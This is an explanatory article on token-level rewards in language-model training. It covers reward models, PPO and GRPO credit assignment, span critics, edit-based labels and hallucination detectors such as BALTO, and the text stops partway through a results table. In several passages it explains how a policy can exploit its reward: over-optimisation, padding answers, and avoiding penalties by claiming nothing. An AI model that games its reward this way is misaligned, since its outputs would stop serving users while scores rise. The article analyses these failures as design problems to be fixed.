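# Token-level rewards from learned reward models: how they are made and how reliable they are

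## One score for a response, or one for each token

A token-level reward is a separate score for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text that a language model generates. Developers who train a model on people's preferences usually use a single score for the whole response. That score comes from a second model that has learned what people tend to prefer. Token-level methods divide that score among the tokens or replace it, in the hope that training can correct the words at fault and leave the rest alone.

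Suppose a model answers a question about French landmarks with "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon, opened in 1889". If each word, number and comma counts as one token, the answer has ten tokens, and only "Lyon" is wrong. A reader will prefer a correct answer to this one, but that preference alone doesn't show which word decided it. Working out how much each token contributed to the score of the whole response is called credit assignment. A single score has to cover every token in a response, and responses can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts the typical response in early preference training at about 500 tokens, and the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to hard competition problems at some 23,000.

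### From preferences to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. In this last step, the language model is called the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

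The reward model is normally a language model with a new final layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Labellers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method most later work follows, ranked four to nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

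To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each contestant a hidden strength and sets A's chance of beating B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, with the chosen response as A.

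The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every response's score would not change any prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team set it so that the answers written by their labellers had an average score of zero. A score of −1 for the Lyon answer is meaningful only relative to a baseline.

The scores are also noisy even before they are divided among tokens. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of a held-out group of labellers with 69.6% accuracy after training on data from the rest. Both figures are for whole responses, which are presumably easier to judge than individual words.

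### Where the score enters the training

Reinforcement learning needs states, actions and rewards. The bandit view treats the whole response as a single action. Writing can also be treated as a series of decisions, which *From r to Q\** (2024) sets out formally. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old text with the new token added to the end.

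*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) adapts the Bradley–Terry formula to token rewards by replacing r(A) and r(B) with the sum of each response's token rewards. A reward of −1 on "Lyon" and 0 on every other token gives the same total as −0.1 on each of the ten tokens, so both fit any comparison between whole answers equally well. Preferences between responses constrain only the total, so something else has to determine how it is split among the tokens.

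The training step looks much the same in every method. For each token the policy wrote, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise or lower that token's log-probability at that position, in proportion to a weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Most disagreement over token rewards is about where this weight should come from.

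Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, starts from a list of rewards with one entry per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the standard layout. Every token receives a small penalty,

−β × (log p(token) − log p₀(token))

where p is the probability under the policy and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning. The reward model's score is then added at the last token only. The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and it is there to prevent over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. With β at 0.05, the value in most of that paper's runs, a policy that has become twice as likely as the frozen copy to write "Lyon" pays about 0.035 for doing so. It would pay exactly the same for becoming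 twice as likely to write "Paris".

PPO has a reward at every token, but only the last one is informative. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out that the policy gets no relevant feedback on the earlier tokens apart from the KL term. In the running example, the −1 falls on "1889", even though "1889" is correct.

PPO repairs this with a value function, a further network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts from any point in the text how much reward is still to come. From its predictions PPO computes an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things turned out with that token than expected:

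advantage = reward at this token + value after it − value before it

The advantage serves as the weight. (In practice PPO blends such differences over several steps, and it stops pushing once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from where it stood when the policy wrote the text.)

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value function. DeepSeek dropped it to save memory and because a value function that is accurate at every token may be hard to train when only the last token gets a score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's runs), subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's result as its advantage. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from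 the reward to a separate term of the objective. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have since stopped using the penalty.

Most current software libraries implement GRPO with a "token-level loss", as *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes. The term refers to how the loss is averaged, not to token rewards. The original version averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The token-level loss weights all tokens in the group equally. Both versions use one advantage per response.

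### The update to ten tokens

Suppose now that the reward model gives −1 to any answer with a factual error and 0 to any other, and that there is no KL penalty. The simplest algorithm copies the score to every token. All ten tokens get a weight of −1, so training makes the nine correct ones less likely along with "Lyon".

A copied score does not affect every token equally, though. A language model turns raw scores for the candidate tokens into probabilities, and with a weight of −1, the raw score of the written token falls in proportion to one minus its probability. Suppose the policy gave "Tower" a probability of 0.99 after "The Eiffel". Its raw score would change by only −0.01, while that of "Lyon", at 0.05, would change by −0.95. If "opened" had a probability of 0.3, because the policy could as well have written "was" or "dates", its change would be −0.7, nearly as large as that of the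 false word. "1889", at 0.6, would change by −0.4, and the probability it lost would go to other candidates, including every wrong year. In general, a copied score changes the least expected tokens most, whether or not they were wrong.

Suppose the token reward is −1 for "Lyon" and 0 for every other token. If the algorithm uses these rewards directly as weights, "Lyon" gets its −0.95 and the other nine tokens don't change. This selectivity makes token rewards attractive.

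Standard reinforcement learning, however, weights each token by its return, the sum of all rewards from that token onwards, rather than by its own reward alone, because an early choice can cause later trouble. "The", "Eiffel", "Tower", the first comma and "in" all come before the penalty, so it counts against them too. With plain returns, only four of the nine correct tokens, those after "Lyon", avoid the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* sums rewards this way in a variant of GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step. A token's advantage there is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

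A value function removes the remaining blame from the other tokens. Suppose the policy names the wrong city in one answer out of twenty, regardless of how it starts the sentence, gets everything else right and never corrects itself. The true value at any point before the city is then −0.05. If the policy writes "Lyon", that token receives a reward of −1, so its advantage is −0.95. No other token changes the expected reward, so the rest have an advantage of zero.

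| Tokens | Score of −1, copied to all | −1 on "Lyon", used directly | −1 on "Lyon", summed into returns | Either reward, with an exact value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The, Eiffel, Tower, comma, in | −1 each | 0 | −1 each | 0 |
| Lyon | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| comma, opened, in, 1889 | −1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column holds for both kinds of reward. If the −1 arrives only at "1889", an exact value function has already dropped to −1 right after "Lyon", so the later penalty is fully predicted. One score for the response is then as good as one for each token. Theorists have proved more general results of this kind under certain assumptions. The case for token rewards therefore depends on how hard it is to learn such a value function from scores that arrive at the end, a practical question whose answer could differ across models and tasks.

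Copying one score to every token is less harmful than the first column suggests, because training averages over many answers. Suppose the policy writes the sentence four times, three times with "Paris" and once with "Lyon". The scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives every token of the Lyon answer −1.73 and every token of the other three +0.58. These weights add up to zero for the opening words, which all four answers share. But "opened in 1889" follows "Lyon" in only one answer, so nothing offsets its negative weight. That weight would cancel only over many more answers with the same mistake but different continuations. Zhang calls the equal advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories", which seems right, because the errors on sound tokens are mostly noise, and noise matters more when 499 sound tokens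 surround a false one than when nine do.

### Reward, value, advantage and causal contribution

Papers on this subject often use "credit" or "token score" to mean four different things, and the example shows how they differ. The token reward is the number that the designer or a learned model assigns to a token. Under PPO's usual layout, it is 0 at "Lyon" and −1 at "1889". A token critic, a model that scores individual tokens or spans, might assign −1 at "Lyon" instead.

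The value is a prediction of the reward still to come. With the score at the end, it is −1 at every point after "Lyon", including just before "1889", because no later token can make the answer correct. It doesn't mean that every token in the second half of the sentence is bad. Outcome reward models, which output at each token the probability that the final answer will be correct, can be misread in the same way. Lambert describes how their training copies the label of the whole response to every token, so the model is trained to predict "wrong" even at the sound tokens of a wrong answer.

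The update uses the advantage, which is a difference between expectations. PPO has always had advantages for individual tokens, but these may not be accurate.

Zhang defines a token's causal contribution by an experiment that returns to the state just before the token, continues one branch from the actual token and another from a replacement, keeps everything else about the procedure the same, and averages the difference in final score. The contribution is therefore defined only relative to a chosen alternative. For "Lyon", it is −1 against "Paris" and 0 against "Marseille", since "Lyon" and "Marseille" are both false. Against the policy's own mix of cities, it is −0.95, which is again the exact advantage.

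Few people run that experiment on every token, because sampling ten continuations from each position in a 500-token response would take 5,000 generations. Trained networks need less computation, but Zhang's survey classes value functions, reward models, AI judges and ratios of probabilities as proxies until someone has calibrated them against real continuations or replacements. Token rewards are one of several approaches. Others improve the value function by sampling continuations from intermediate points, or score whole reasoning steps. A method that outperforms GRPO, which copies the same advantage to every token, may not outperform a good value function.

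### What makes a token misaligned

A misaligned token is one at which a response goes wrong by a stated standard, such as by being false, harmful, or contrary to the instruction. "Lyon" is a very clear case, and "1899" would be just as clear if the sentence had said "Paris" and ended with that date. An encyclopaedia can confirm the error, two checkers would mark the same word, and changing that word corrects the sentence. But marking "Lyon" is still a convention, because changing the subject to a tower that is in Lyon would also correct the sentence. The error lies in the combination of subject and place, and it is natural to assign it to the later token because the sentence could still have turned out true after "in".

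A condescending tone is much harder to attribute to particular tokens. In "Well, as even a beginner would know, the Eiffel Tower is actually in Paris", the words "even", "beginner" and "actually" all contribute to the tone. Each is harmless in other sentences, deleting any one of them leaves the tone roughly the same, and some readers would not object at all. Replacing a single token could therefore show almost no contribution anywhere in a sentence that is plainly rude. Two careful labellers who agree that the answer is condescending may still mark different words. Omissions are even harder to attribute, because if a response about mixing cleaning products leaves out the warning, none of the tokens it contains is the wrong one.

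Harm is also hard to score because it depends on how people use the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT team first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the output would be used. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. If people struggle to apply a standard to a whole response, a model can still use it to score single tokens, but it is not obvious what would make those scores right or wrong. Results on factual errors should therefore not be assumed to hold for tone or harm without separate evidence.

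To judge a method that claims to score tokens, we need to know whether the low score falls on "Lyon" or just somewhere in an answer that deserved a low score. We also need to know whether a policy trained on these scores ends up better than one trained on a single score with equal care and computing power. Every learned scorer will make some mistakes, so it also matters whether they average out over thousands of updates, as much of the misplaced blame in GRPO does, or are all biased in the same direction, so that the policy learns to exploit them.

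## Critics trained on marked words and spans

A preference between two whole answers fixes only the total of the token rewards. The most direct way to find out how to split that total among the tokens is to have people or an AI model mark the good or bad parts of a response. A critic then learns to predict the marks, and its predictions serve as rewards. Several teams built such critics between 2023 and 2025. They differ mainly in who marks the responses and how the marks are converted into numbers.

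### Errors marked by people

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues paid crowd workers to mark errors in answers to factual questions. T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, had written the answers from a few encyclopaedia passages. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. When an answer left out information it needed, they highlighted the passage sentences that contained it.

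Two workers seldom chose exactly the same words, and the team therefore scored larger pieces of text. Relevance gets a score for each sub-sentence (they cut sentences at commas and semicolons), factual accuracy for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer. Each error type has its own critic, a small text classifier. The critics for relevance and facts give +1 to a piece without an error and −1 to a piece with one. The completeness critic learns from pairs of answers, as an ordinary reward model does. PPO then receives

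reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness − KL penalty

where each critic's score arrives at the last token of its piece and is zero everywhere else.

In "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon, opened in 1889", the commas make three sub-sentences. All are relevant, so each gets a reward of +0.3 at its end. The false city brings a penalty of 0.5, but factual errors are scored by sentence, so the penalty is applied at "1889", where a whole-response reward would also have been placed. The method therefore locates a false fact more precisely than a whole-response reward only when an answer has several sentences. The relevance critic scores smaller units, but the team still discarded marked spans of fewer than five words before training it, because most of them carried little information or came from overly strict workers.

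For comparison, the team trained a second T5-large policy on a single score learned from the same workers' preferences between pairs of whole answers. On 200 test questions, workers preferred the policy with several critics 61 times and the other policy 49 times, a margin that chance could easily produce, and called the rest ties. The policy with several critics also made fewer factual errors. It won more clearly on completeness, by 39 to 19, the one property its critics scored for the whole answer.

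The baseline's reward model also predicted the workers' preferences with only 57.2% accuracy, not much better than chance, while the critics for single error types reached 70% to 78% on their own tasks. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that one specific kind of error is easier to judge than overall quality. If so, some of the gain came from asking clearer questions and would have appeared with larger units of text too.

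Splitting the reward by error type also created a new problem, because the critics reward conflicting behavior. When the team removed the relevance critic, which had penalized padding, answers grew by about three quarters as the policy copied long stretches from the passages. Every sentence without a factual error earns another +0.5, so the policy can increase its total reward by writing more, which may partly explain the growth.

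A second experiment in the same paper used no marked spans but gives some evidence on whether the timing of a reward matters. GPT-2 large, another model of under a billion parameters, continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, scored the result. One policy received a single score at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. These rewards add up to the single score apart from a constant, so the two methods would be equivalent with an exact value function. In practice, sentence rewards reduced toxicity more. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single score, compared with 0.192 before training. The texts were at most 48 tokens long. However, the value function was a smaller network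 than the policy, to save memory, and the team tuned the KL penalty separately for each policy, so timing was not the only difference.

### Labels from minimal edits

Another way to find the errors in a response is to get a corrected version and see what changed. In three papers from 2024, an AI model repaired poor responses with as few changes as possible.

The three methods give the editing model different information. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave Anthropic's Claude 2 only the response that people had rejected. *TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, gave GPT-4 both the rejected and the preferred response and told it to work out why people preferred the second. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dealt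 with mathematics and question answering, where correct solutions exist. It gave Claude 2 the correct solution and had it find the first wrong step, then rewrite the faulty solution from there.

*TLCR* has the simplest rule for turning an edit into labels. A program finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that leads from one text to the other (the Levenshtein distance). Tokens that the editor deleted or replaced are negative, tokens that it added or put in their place are positive, and all others are neutral. For the Lyon sentence, the labels depend on which repair the editor picks:

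| Repair | Edits | Negative tokens in the original | Positive tokens in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Lyon" with "Paris" | 1 | Lyon | Paris |
| Add "not" before "in Lyon" | 1 | none | not |
| Delete "in Lyon" and its commas | 4 | comma, in, Lyon, comma | none |

Replacing "Lyon" with "Paris", adding "not", and deleting the phrase all make the sentence true, but they produce different labels. Replacing the city marks only "Lyon" as wrong, as intended. Adding "not" leaves "Lyon" neutral, and asking for the fewest changes doesn't rule this out, because it also takes only one edit. Deleting the phrase marks two commas and a preposition as wrong when they aren't. A good editor will nearly always write "Paris", but many errors have no repair as obvious as that, and the critic then learns the editor's habits along with the error.

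### From an edit to a number

Xu and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula and take the average of a response's token rewards as its score. The Paris and Lyon versions both have ten tokens, nine of them shared. If the shared tokens earn the same in both versions, they cancel, which leaves

P(Paris version preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(Paris) − r(Lyon)) / 10))

The preference now applies to only two tokens. If the editor changes several tokens, the formula again constrains only their total. This assumes that the scores of the unchanged tokens cancel, but the context differs, so the critic may score "1889" differently after "Paris" than after "Lyon". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously prove that this way of allocating reward works.

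Because of the division by ten, rewards of +1 for "Paris" and −1 for "Lyon" would predict the preference with a probability of only 55%. A probability of 88% requires a gap of 20 between the two rewards, or 400 if the responses were 200 tokens long. Training therefore pushes the critic towards a more extreme score for a one-word error in a long response than for the same error in a short one.

The critic in *TLCR* is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates how likely a token is to be positive given the text before it. Its output D lies between 0 and 1. Training pulls D towards 1 for positive tokens, towards 0 for negative ones and towards 0.5 for neutral ones, and the reward is

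reward = 2D − 1

If D is 0.1 for "Lyon", the reward is −0.8. If D is 0.5 for "opened", the reward is 0. The paper presents this as a way to capture degrees of preference, which an earlier type of token reward with fixed values of +1, 0 and −1 can't express. What the number measures follows from the training loss. A well-fitted discriminator outputs the average label of similar tokens, which is the share of positive ones plus half the share of neutral ones. Doubling that and subtracting one gives

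reward = P(positive) − P(negative)

The continuous reward is therefore the average of the fixed labels. Its size reflects how consistently the editor changes such a token, not how much harm the token does. A misspelling that GPT-4 corrects every time would get −1, while a dangerous dose that it corrects half the time would get −0.5.

Chen and colleagues don't train a classifier at all. They train a second language model to produce Claude 2's rewrites, and then read off how probable that model finds each token of the policy's own solution. A rewriter that changes as little as possible should give a high probability to tokens it would copy and a low one to tokens it would replace. The reward is the probability minus 0.5, cut off at limits that depend on the solution:

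- in a wrong solution, between −0.1 and 0
- in a correct solution, between 0 and +0.5

Suppose the rewriter gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.02 and "opened" 0.98. "Lyon" would score −0.48, which the limit changes to −0.1. "Opened" would score +0.48, which becomes 0, so only "Lyon" is penalized. In a correct answer, nearly every token that the rewriter would copy earns close to +0.5, so rewards are less selective than penalties. The method only works for tasks with an answer key, because the rewriter needs the correct solution as input whenever it scores an answer.

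### How much the token scores added

All three 2024 papers report better results than PPO with a whole-response reward. They used since-replaced models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the absolute scores are of historical interest. The comparisons within each paper are more useful, because two of the papers separate the effect of the edited data from that of scoring tokens.

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Ordinary PPO won 46.5% of the comparisons, a figure they took from earlier work. PPO with the edited pairs and one score per response won 51.2%, and adding token rewards raised this to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points. The edited data account for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained, and the remaining 0.4 is well within the noise. The edited data also raised the reward model's accuracy from 58.2% to 85.2%.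 Claude may have favoured policies that had learned from its own edits, but this would help both new versions.

Chen and colleagues started from Llama 2 models already tuned for the tasks. Their 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.1% on question answering, against 55.7% for PPO with a whole-response reward and 58.6% for PPO with a value function. In mathematics, the figures were 38.2%, 35.8% and 36.4%. But besides learning from token rewards, the policy learned to imitate the rewritten solutions, with extra weight on the changed tokens. Plain supervised training on such rewrites reached 38.1% in mathematics, practically the same as the full method.

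They then removed one component at a time from the 13-billion-parameter version. Without token-level scores, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three tests and rose by 0.2 on the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Training without the imitation cut accuracy on GSM8K from 56.6% to 7.4%, which suggests that token rewards can badly damage a policy when nothing else constrains it. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the search space, since token rewards discourage mistakes but don't provide a correct solution.

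*TLCR* compared continuous token rewards with whole-response rewards and with token rewards fixed at +1 and −1. It used Llama-2-7B as both policy and discriminator, with preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports that continuous rewards gave consistent gains over both alternatives on open-ended generation. The gain over fixed rewards is plausible, because rounding gives a token that the editor changes slightly more often than not the same penalty as one that it always changes.

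### Written critiques turned into rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns written critiques with quoted phrases into token rewards. To make the labels, GPT-4o reasons about a response step by step, writes a short critique and then lists a few phrases as good or poor. Each phrase must be an exact quotation from the response, and the critique must support its rating. Llama-3.1-8B learns from these labels to produce both the critique and the list. During training, a program finds each quoted phrase in the response and gives every token in a good phrase +1, every token in a poor one −1 and all other tokens 0. PPO trains the policy on these rewards.

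About 30% of tokens get a non-zero reward. The pipeline discards quoted phrases that do not occur in the response, which make up between 0.93% and 2.47% of the quoted phrases, depending on the task. This removes invented quotations, but a phrase that does occur in the response can still be the wrong one to blame.

Suppose the critic lists "in Lyon" as poor and "opened in 1889" as good for the Lyon answer. Two tokens get −1 and three get +1, so the false answer earns +1 in total. The penalty also grows with the length of the quotation, regardless of how serious the error is. If each word is one token, "As even a beginner would know" would subtract six points from a condescending answer, while the wrong city subtracts two.

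The scheme still worked well with 8-billion-parameter policies. The table shows how much the summaries overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE-L), the average share of programming problems solved on the first attempt, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning about the response.

| Task | PPO, one score per response | Span rewards, marked without reasoning | Span rewards, marked after reasoning |
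|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming (%) | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Open-ended answers (%) | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

The full method won on every task. It also beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Span rewards from the hastier labels (middle column) did worse than a single score on programming and open-ended answers, and on programming they left the policy below the 61.1% it had before training. Both versions used the same unit of reward, so the quality of the marks decided whether finer rewards helped or hurt. The comparison with PPO is less clean because, for summaries and open-ended answers, the PPO baseline learned from preference pairs that came with the datasets, while the span critic learned from GPT-4o's new critiques. On those tasks, the two methods differ in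 the source of their training data as well as in their unit of reward.

Marking more tokens in summaries lowered ROUGE-L. When about 70% of tokens were labeled, many of the labels fell on verbs and function words, and the policy scored 0.196, compared with 0.195 before reinforcement learning. Two other changes also lowered the score, but by less. Giving full rewards only to nouns and verbs inside the marked phrases resulted in 0.237, and concentrating the reward at the start of each phrase resulted in 0.253.

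The critic was only moderately good at reproducing GPT-4o's marks. In open-ended answers, 46% of the tokens it marked as poor were ones that GPT-4o had also marked as poor, and it found 22% of all such tokens. For code the figures were 84% and 71%. Yet when three reviewers looked at 100 outputs per task, they accepted 82% of the critic's marks for open-ended answers and 94% for code. Both results can be right, because the reviewers judged whether a mark was correct and followed from the critique, and a critique could reasonably single out many different phrases in a weak essay. Wang and colleagues argue that missed tokens do little damage because they get no reward, whereas a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update. Their argument makes the missed tokens in open-ended answers less worrying, but it does not apply to the tokens that the critic marked as poor and GPT-4o did not.

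Penalizing the faulty token directly should also speed up learning. PPO's advantage estimate discounts later rewards, typically by about 5% per token, so a penalty at the end of a response has 36% of its strength at a token 20 places earlier. A penalty placed on the faulty token itself applies there in full, which makes it 2.8 times as strong. This calculation holds the value function fixed, however, and an accurate value function would already predict a lower reward right after the faulty token.

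### What the marks get wrong

Minimal edits can give true statements negative marks, because one wrong word early in a response can force the editor to rewrite a whole sentence further down. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a response names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The editor correctly replaces iron with aluminium, then has to rewrite a later sentence about iron's role in minerals and in the Earth's core, which was true but no longer fits. All the replaced words count as worse than their replacements, including those in the true sentence.

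Omissions cause trouble for every kind of mark. When the answer about mixing cleaning products leaves out the warning, the editor in *TLCR* adds one. The warning's tokens are labeled positive, but nothing in the original answer is labeled negative. The policy therefore gets no penalty for the omission, and it can earn the reward only if it happens to write a warning. When a solution skips a step, the rewriter of Chen and colleagues would give a low probability to the token that appears where the missing step should begin, so that token would be penalized even though it may be correct.

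A critic that has to quote phrases from the output also has trouble with omissions. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the critique says that a summary omits a writer's worry that publishers may reject her manuscript, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The instructions to GPT-4o allow a phrase to count as poor if something more important could replace it, but the policy still receives −1 on two harmless phrases because of the omission. Of the designs discussed here, only the completeness critic of Wu and colleagues handles omissions sensibly, by scoring the whole answer instead of individual tokens.

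AI annotators add errors of their own. If an editor model had the Eiffel Tower opening in 1887, it would "correct" the true date, and the critic would learn to penalize "1889". Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the annotator the correct solution. *TLCR* reduces it somewhat by supplying the preferred response, which may also contain errors. Critics that check claims against outside sources can also help. Xu and colleagues assume that every edit is an improvement. Wang and colleagues found mistakes in fewer than 3% of GPT-4o's annotations, mostly phrases that were too broad or only loosely connected to the critique. The critic trained on those annotations adds further mistakes when it imitates them.

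Human marks are not obviously better than a model's. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's critiques of summaries with human feedback, ROUGE-L fell from 0.291 to 0.286.

### The cost of marks and critics

Marking errors need not cost more than comparing answers. Wu and colleagues paid workers about $1.65 per question for either task, and both tasks took about six minutes. A worker either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers, which gave preferences for six pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

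Wang and colleagues paid OpenAI $72.65 for the AI labels in all three of their datasets, or between $0.0016 and $0.0036 per response. That is several hundred times less than the human marks cost, although the tasks differ. Quoting a few phrases instead of labelling each token also saves money, because it cut the annotation for open-ended answers from 273 tokens per response to 40.

A token critic can take the same amount of compute to run as an ordinary reward model of equal size. A critic like the one in *TLCR* computes a score from the model's internal state at every token, instead of only the last, in one pass. Xu and colleagues needed 0.3 hours to train their reward model instead of 0.2, but PPO reached its best result in two hours instead of four. The three small critics of Wu and colleagues added roughly 1% to training time for question answering. Their toxicity experiment was less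 efficient because it had to query the classifier again after every sentence.

Wang and colleagues found that training with a critic that writes text took only 9% to 11% longer per step than PPO, even though such a critic generates a paragraph where a reward model computes one number.

Repeating the annotation may take more work than doing it the first time. Each new task needs its own list of error types, a suitable unit for each and a new set of marks, which Wu and colleagues count among the main limitations of their method. The marks are also specific to the model that made the mistakes. Wu and colleagues didn't use their critics to score ChatGPT's answers when they compared it with their policy, because critics trained on T5-large's errors might not recognise another model's.

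## Detectors of unsupported claims as a source of token rewards

A critic trained on marked text has to apply what it learned to errors it has never seen. For factual errors, a detector can instead check each new answer against evidence while the policy trains. A factual error such as "Lyon" is also the clearest kind of misaligned token.

Much of this work concerns models that answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the typical failure as a date, figure or causal link that appears in a fluent, mostly correct answer but not in the document. Researchers call such unsupported claims hallucinations and have focused mostly on detecting them. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents a detector that works on individual tokens and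 mentions rewards only as a possible further use. Two other systems from 2026 did train policies using rewards from detectors. BALTO has a language model check answers against a document, and Features as Rewards looks for signs of error in a model's internal activations.

### How BALTO weights tokens

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as an evaluator. The evaluator lists the factual claims in an answer, looks for the matching passage in the document and judges each claim correct or incorrect. A claim counts as incorrect if it contradicts the document or the document doesn't contain it. The evaluator then quotes the smallest wrong part of each incorrect claim, and a program finds that quotation among the answer's tokens. If the evaluator can't isolate a smaller part, the program marks the whole claim.

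In a pilot, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average, with a median of 1.87%. Yet 94.7% of the groups of answers to the same prompt included at least one answer with a hallucination. Penalizing whole responses would therefore affect nearly every group, and almost all of the penalized tokens would be ones that were not hallucinated.

BALTO gives each token an advantage that depends on two counts, the number of wrong tokens N⁻ and the number of supported factual tokens N⁺:

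- a wrong token gets −1
- a supported factual token gets N⁻/N⁺
- any other token gets 0

Suppose the evaluator marks "Lyon" as wrong and counts "Eiffel", "Tower", "opened" and "1889" as supported. "Lyon" gets −1, the four supported tokens get +0.25 each, and the commas and small words get nothing. The total is always zero when both kinds of token are present, because

N⁻ × (−1) + N⁺ × (N⁻/N⁺) = −N⁻ + N⁻ = 0

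An answer without errors gets zero everywhere, so the policy learns nothing from it. In an answer without supported tokens, only the penalties remain.

The algorithm uses these numbers directly as weights. It doesn't sum them into returns, so the words before "Lyon" aren't penalized for it, and it doesn't compare the answer with others in its group. If all the sampled answers to a prompt contain an error, GRPO with a reward of 1 for an error-free answer and 0 for any other learns nothing from that prompt, but BALTO can still correct every answer.

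The reason for the balance is that penalties alone put all of the pressure against making factual claims. In a 300-token answer with 8 wrong tokens and 100 supported ones, the weights would add up to −8. The probability that wrong tokens lose goes to whatever else the policy might have written there, including vaguer words and the end of the answer. A policy can avoid every penalty by claiming nothing, which favours short answers.

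With a fixed bonus of 0.3 per supported token, the answer instead gets +30 for its 100 supported tokens and −8 for its errors, so training reinforces it on balance despite the errors. Padding it with another 100 tokens of easy, true statements would add another 30. Under BALTO's rule, each supported token in the original answer gets 0.08, and the same padding would cut that to 0.04 and leave the total at zero.

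### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on three datasets that pair questions with documents. RAGTruth covers several kinds of task and source. FinLLM-Eval contains questions about finance, where one wrong figure can ruin an analysis. ConFiQA's documents deliberately contradict facts the model has learned, and the model is supposed to follow the documents anyway.

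The team compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO. One used the 1-or-0 reward described above, and the other used the share of correct claims as its reward. They also tested FSPO, an earlier token-level method that starts from the response's advantage and flips its sign for claims that don't match it, such as a correct claim in a poor answer. In the table, the number before the slash is faithfulness, the percentage of answers without a single hallucinated claim. The number after it is informativeness, the percentage of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer.

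| Policy and method | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| 8B, GRPO, 1 or 0 | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| 8B, GRPO, share of claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| 8B, FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| 8B, BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| 4B, untrained | 80.3 / – | 62.2 / – | 57.1 / – |
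| 4B, GRPO, 1 or 0 | 97.8 / 96.3 | 89.8 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 23.3 |
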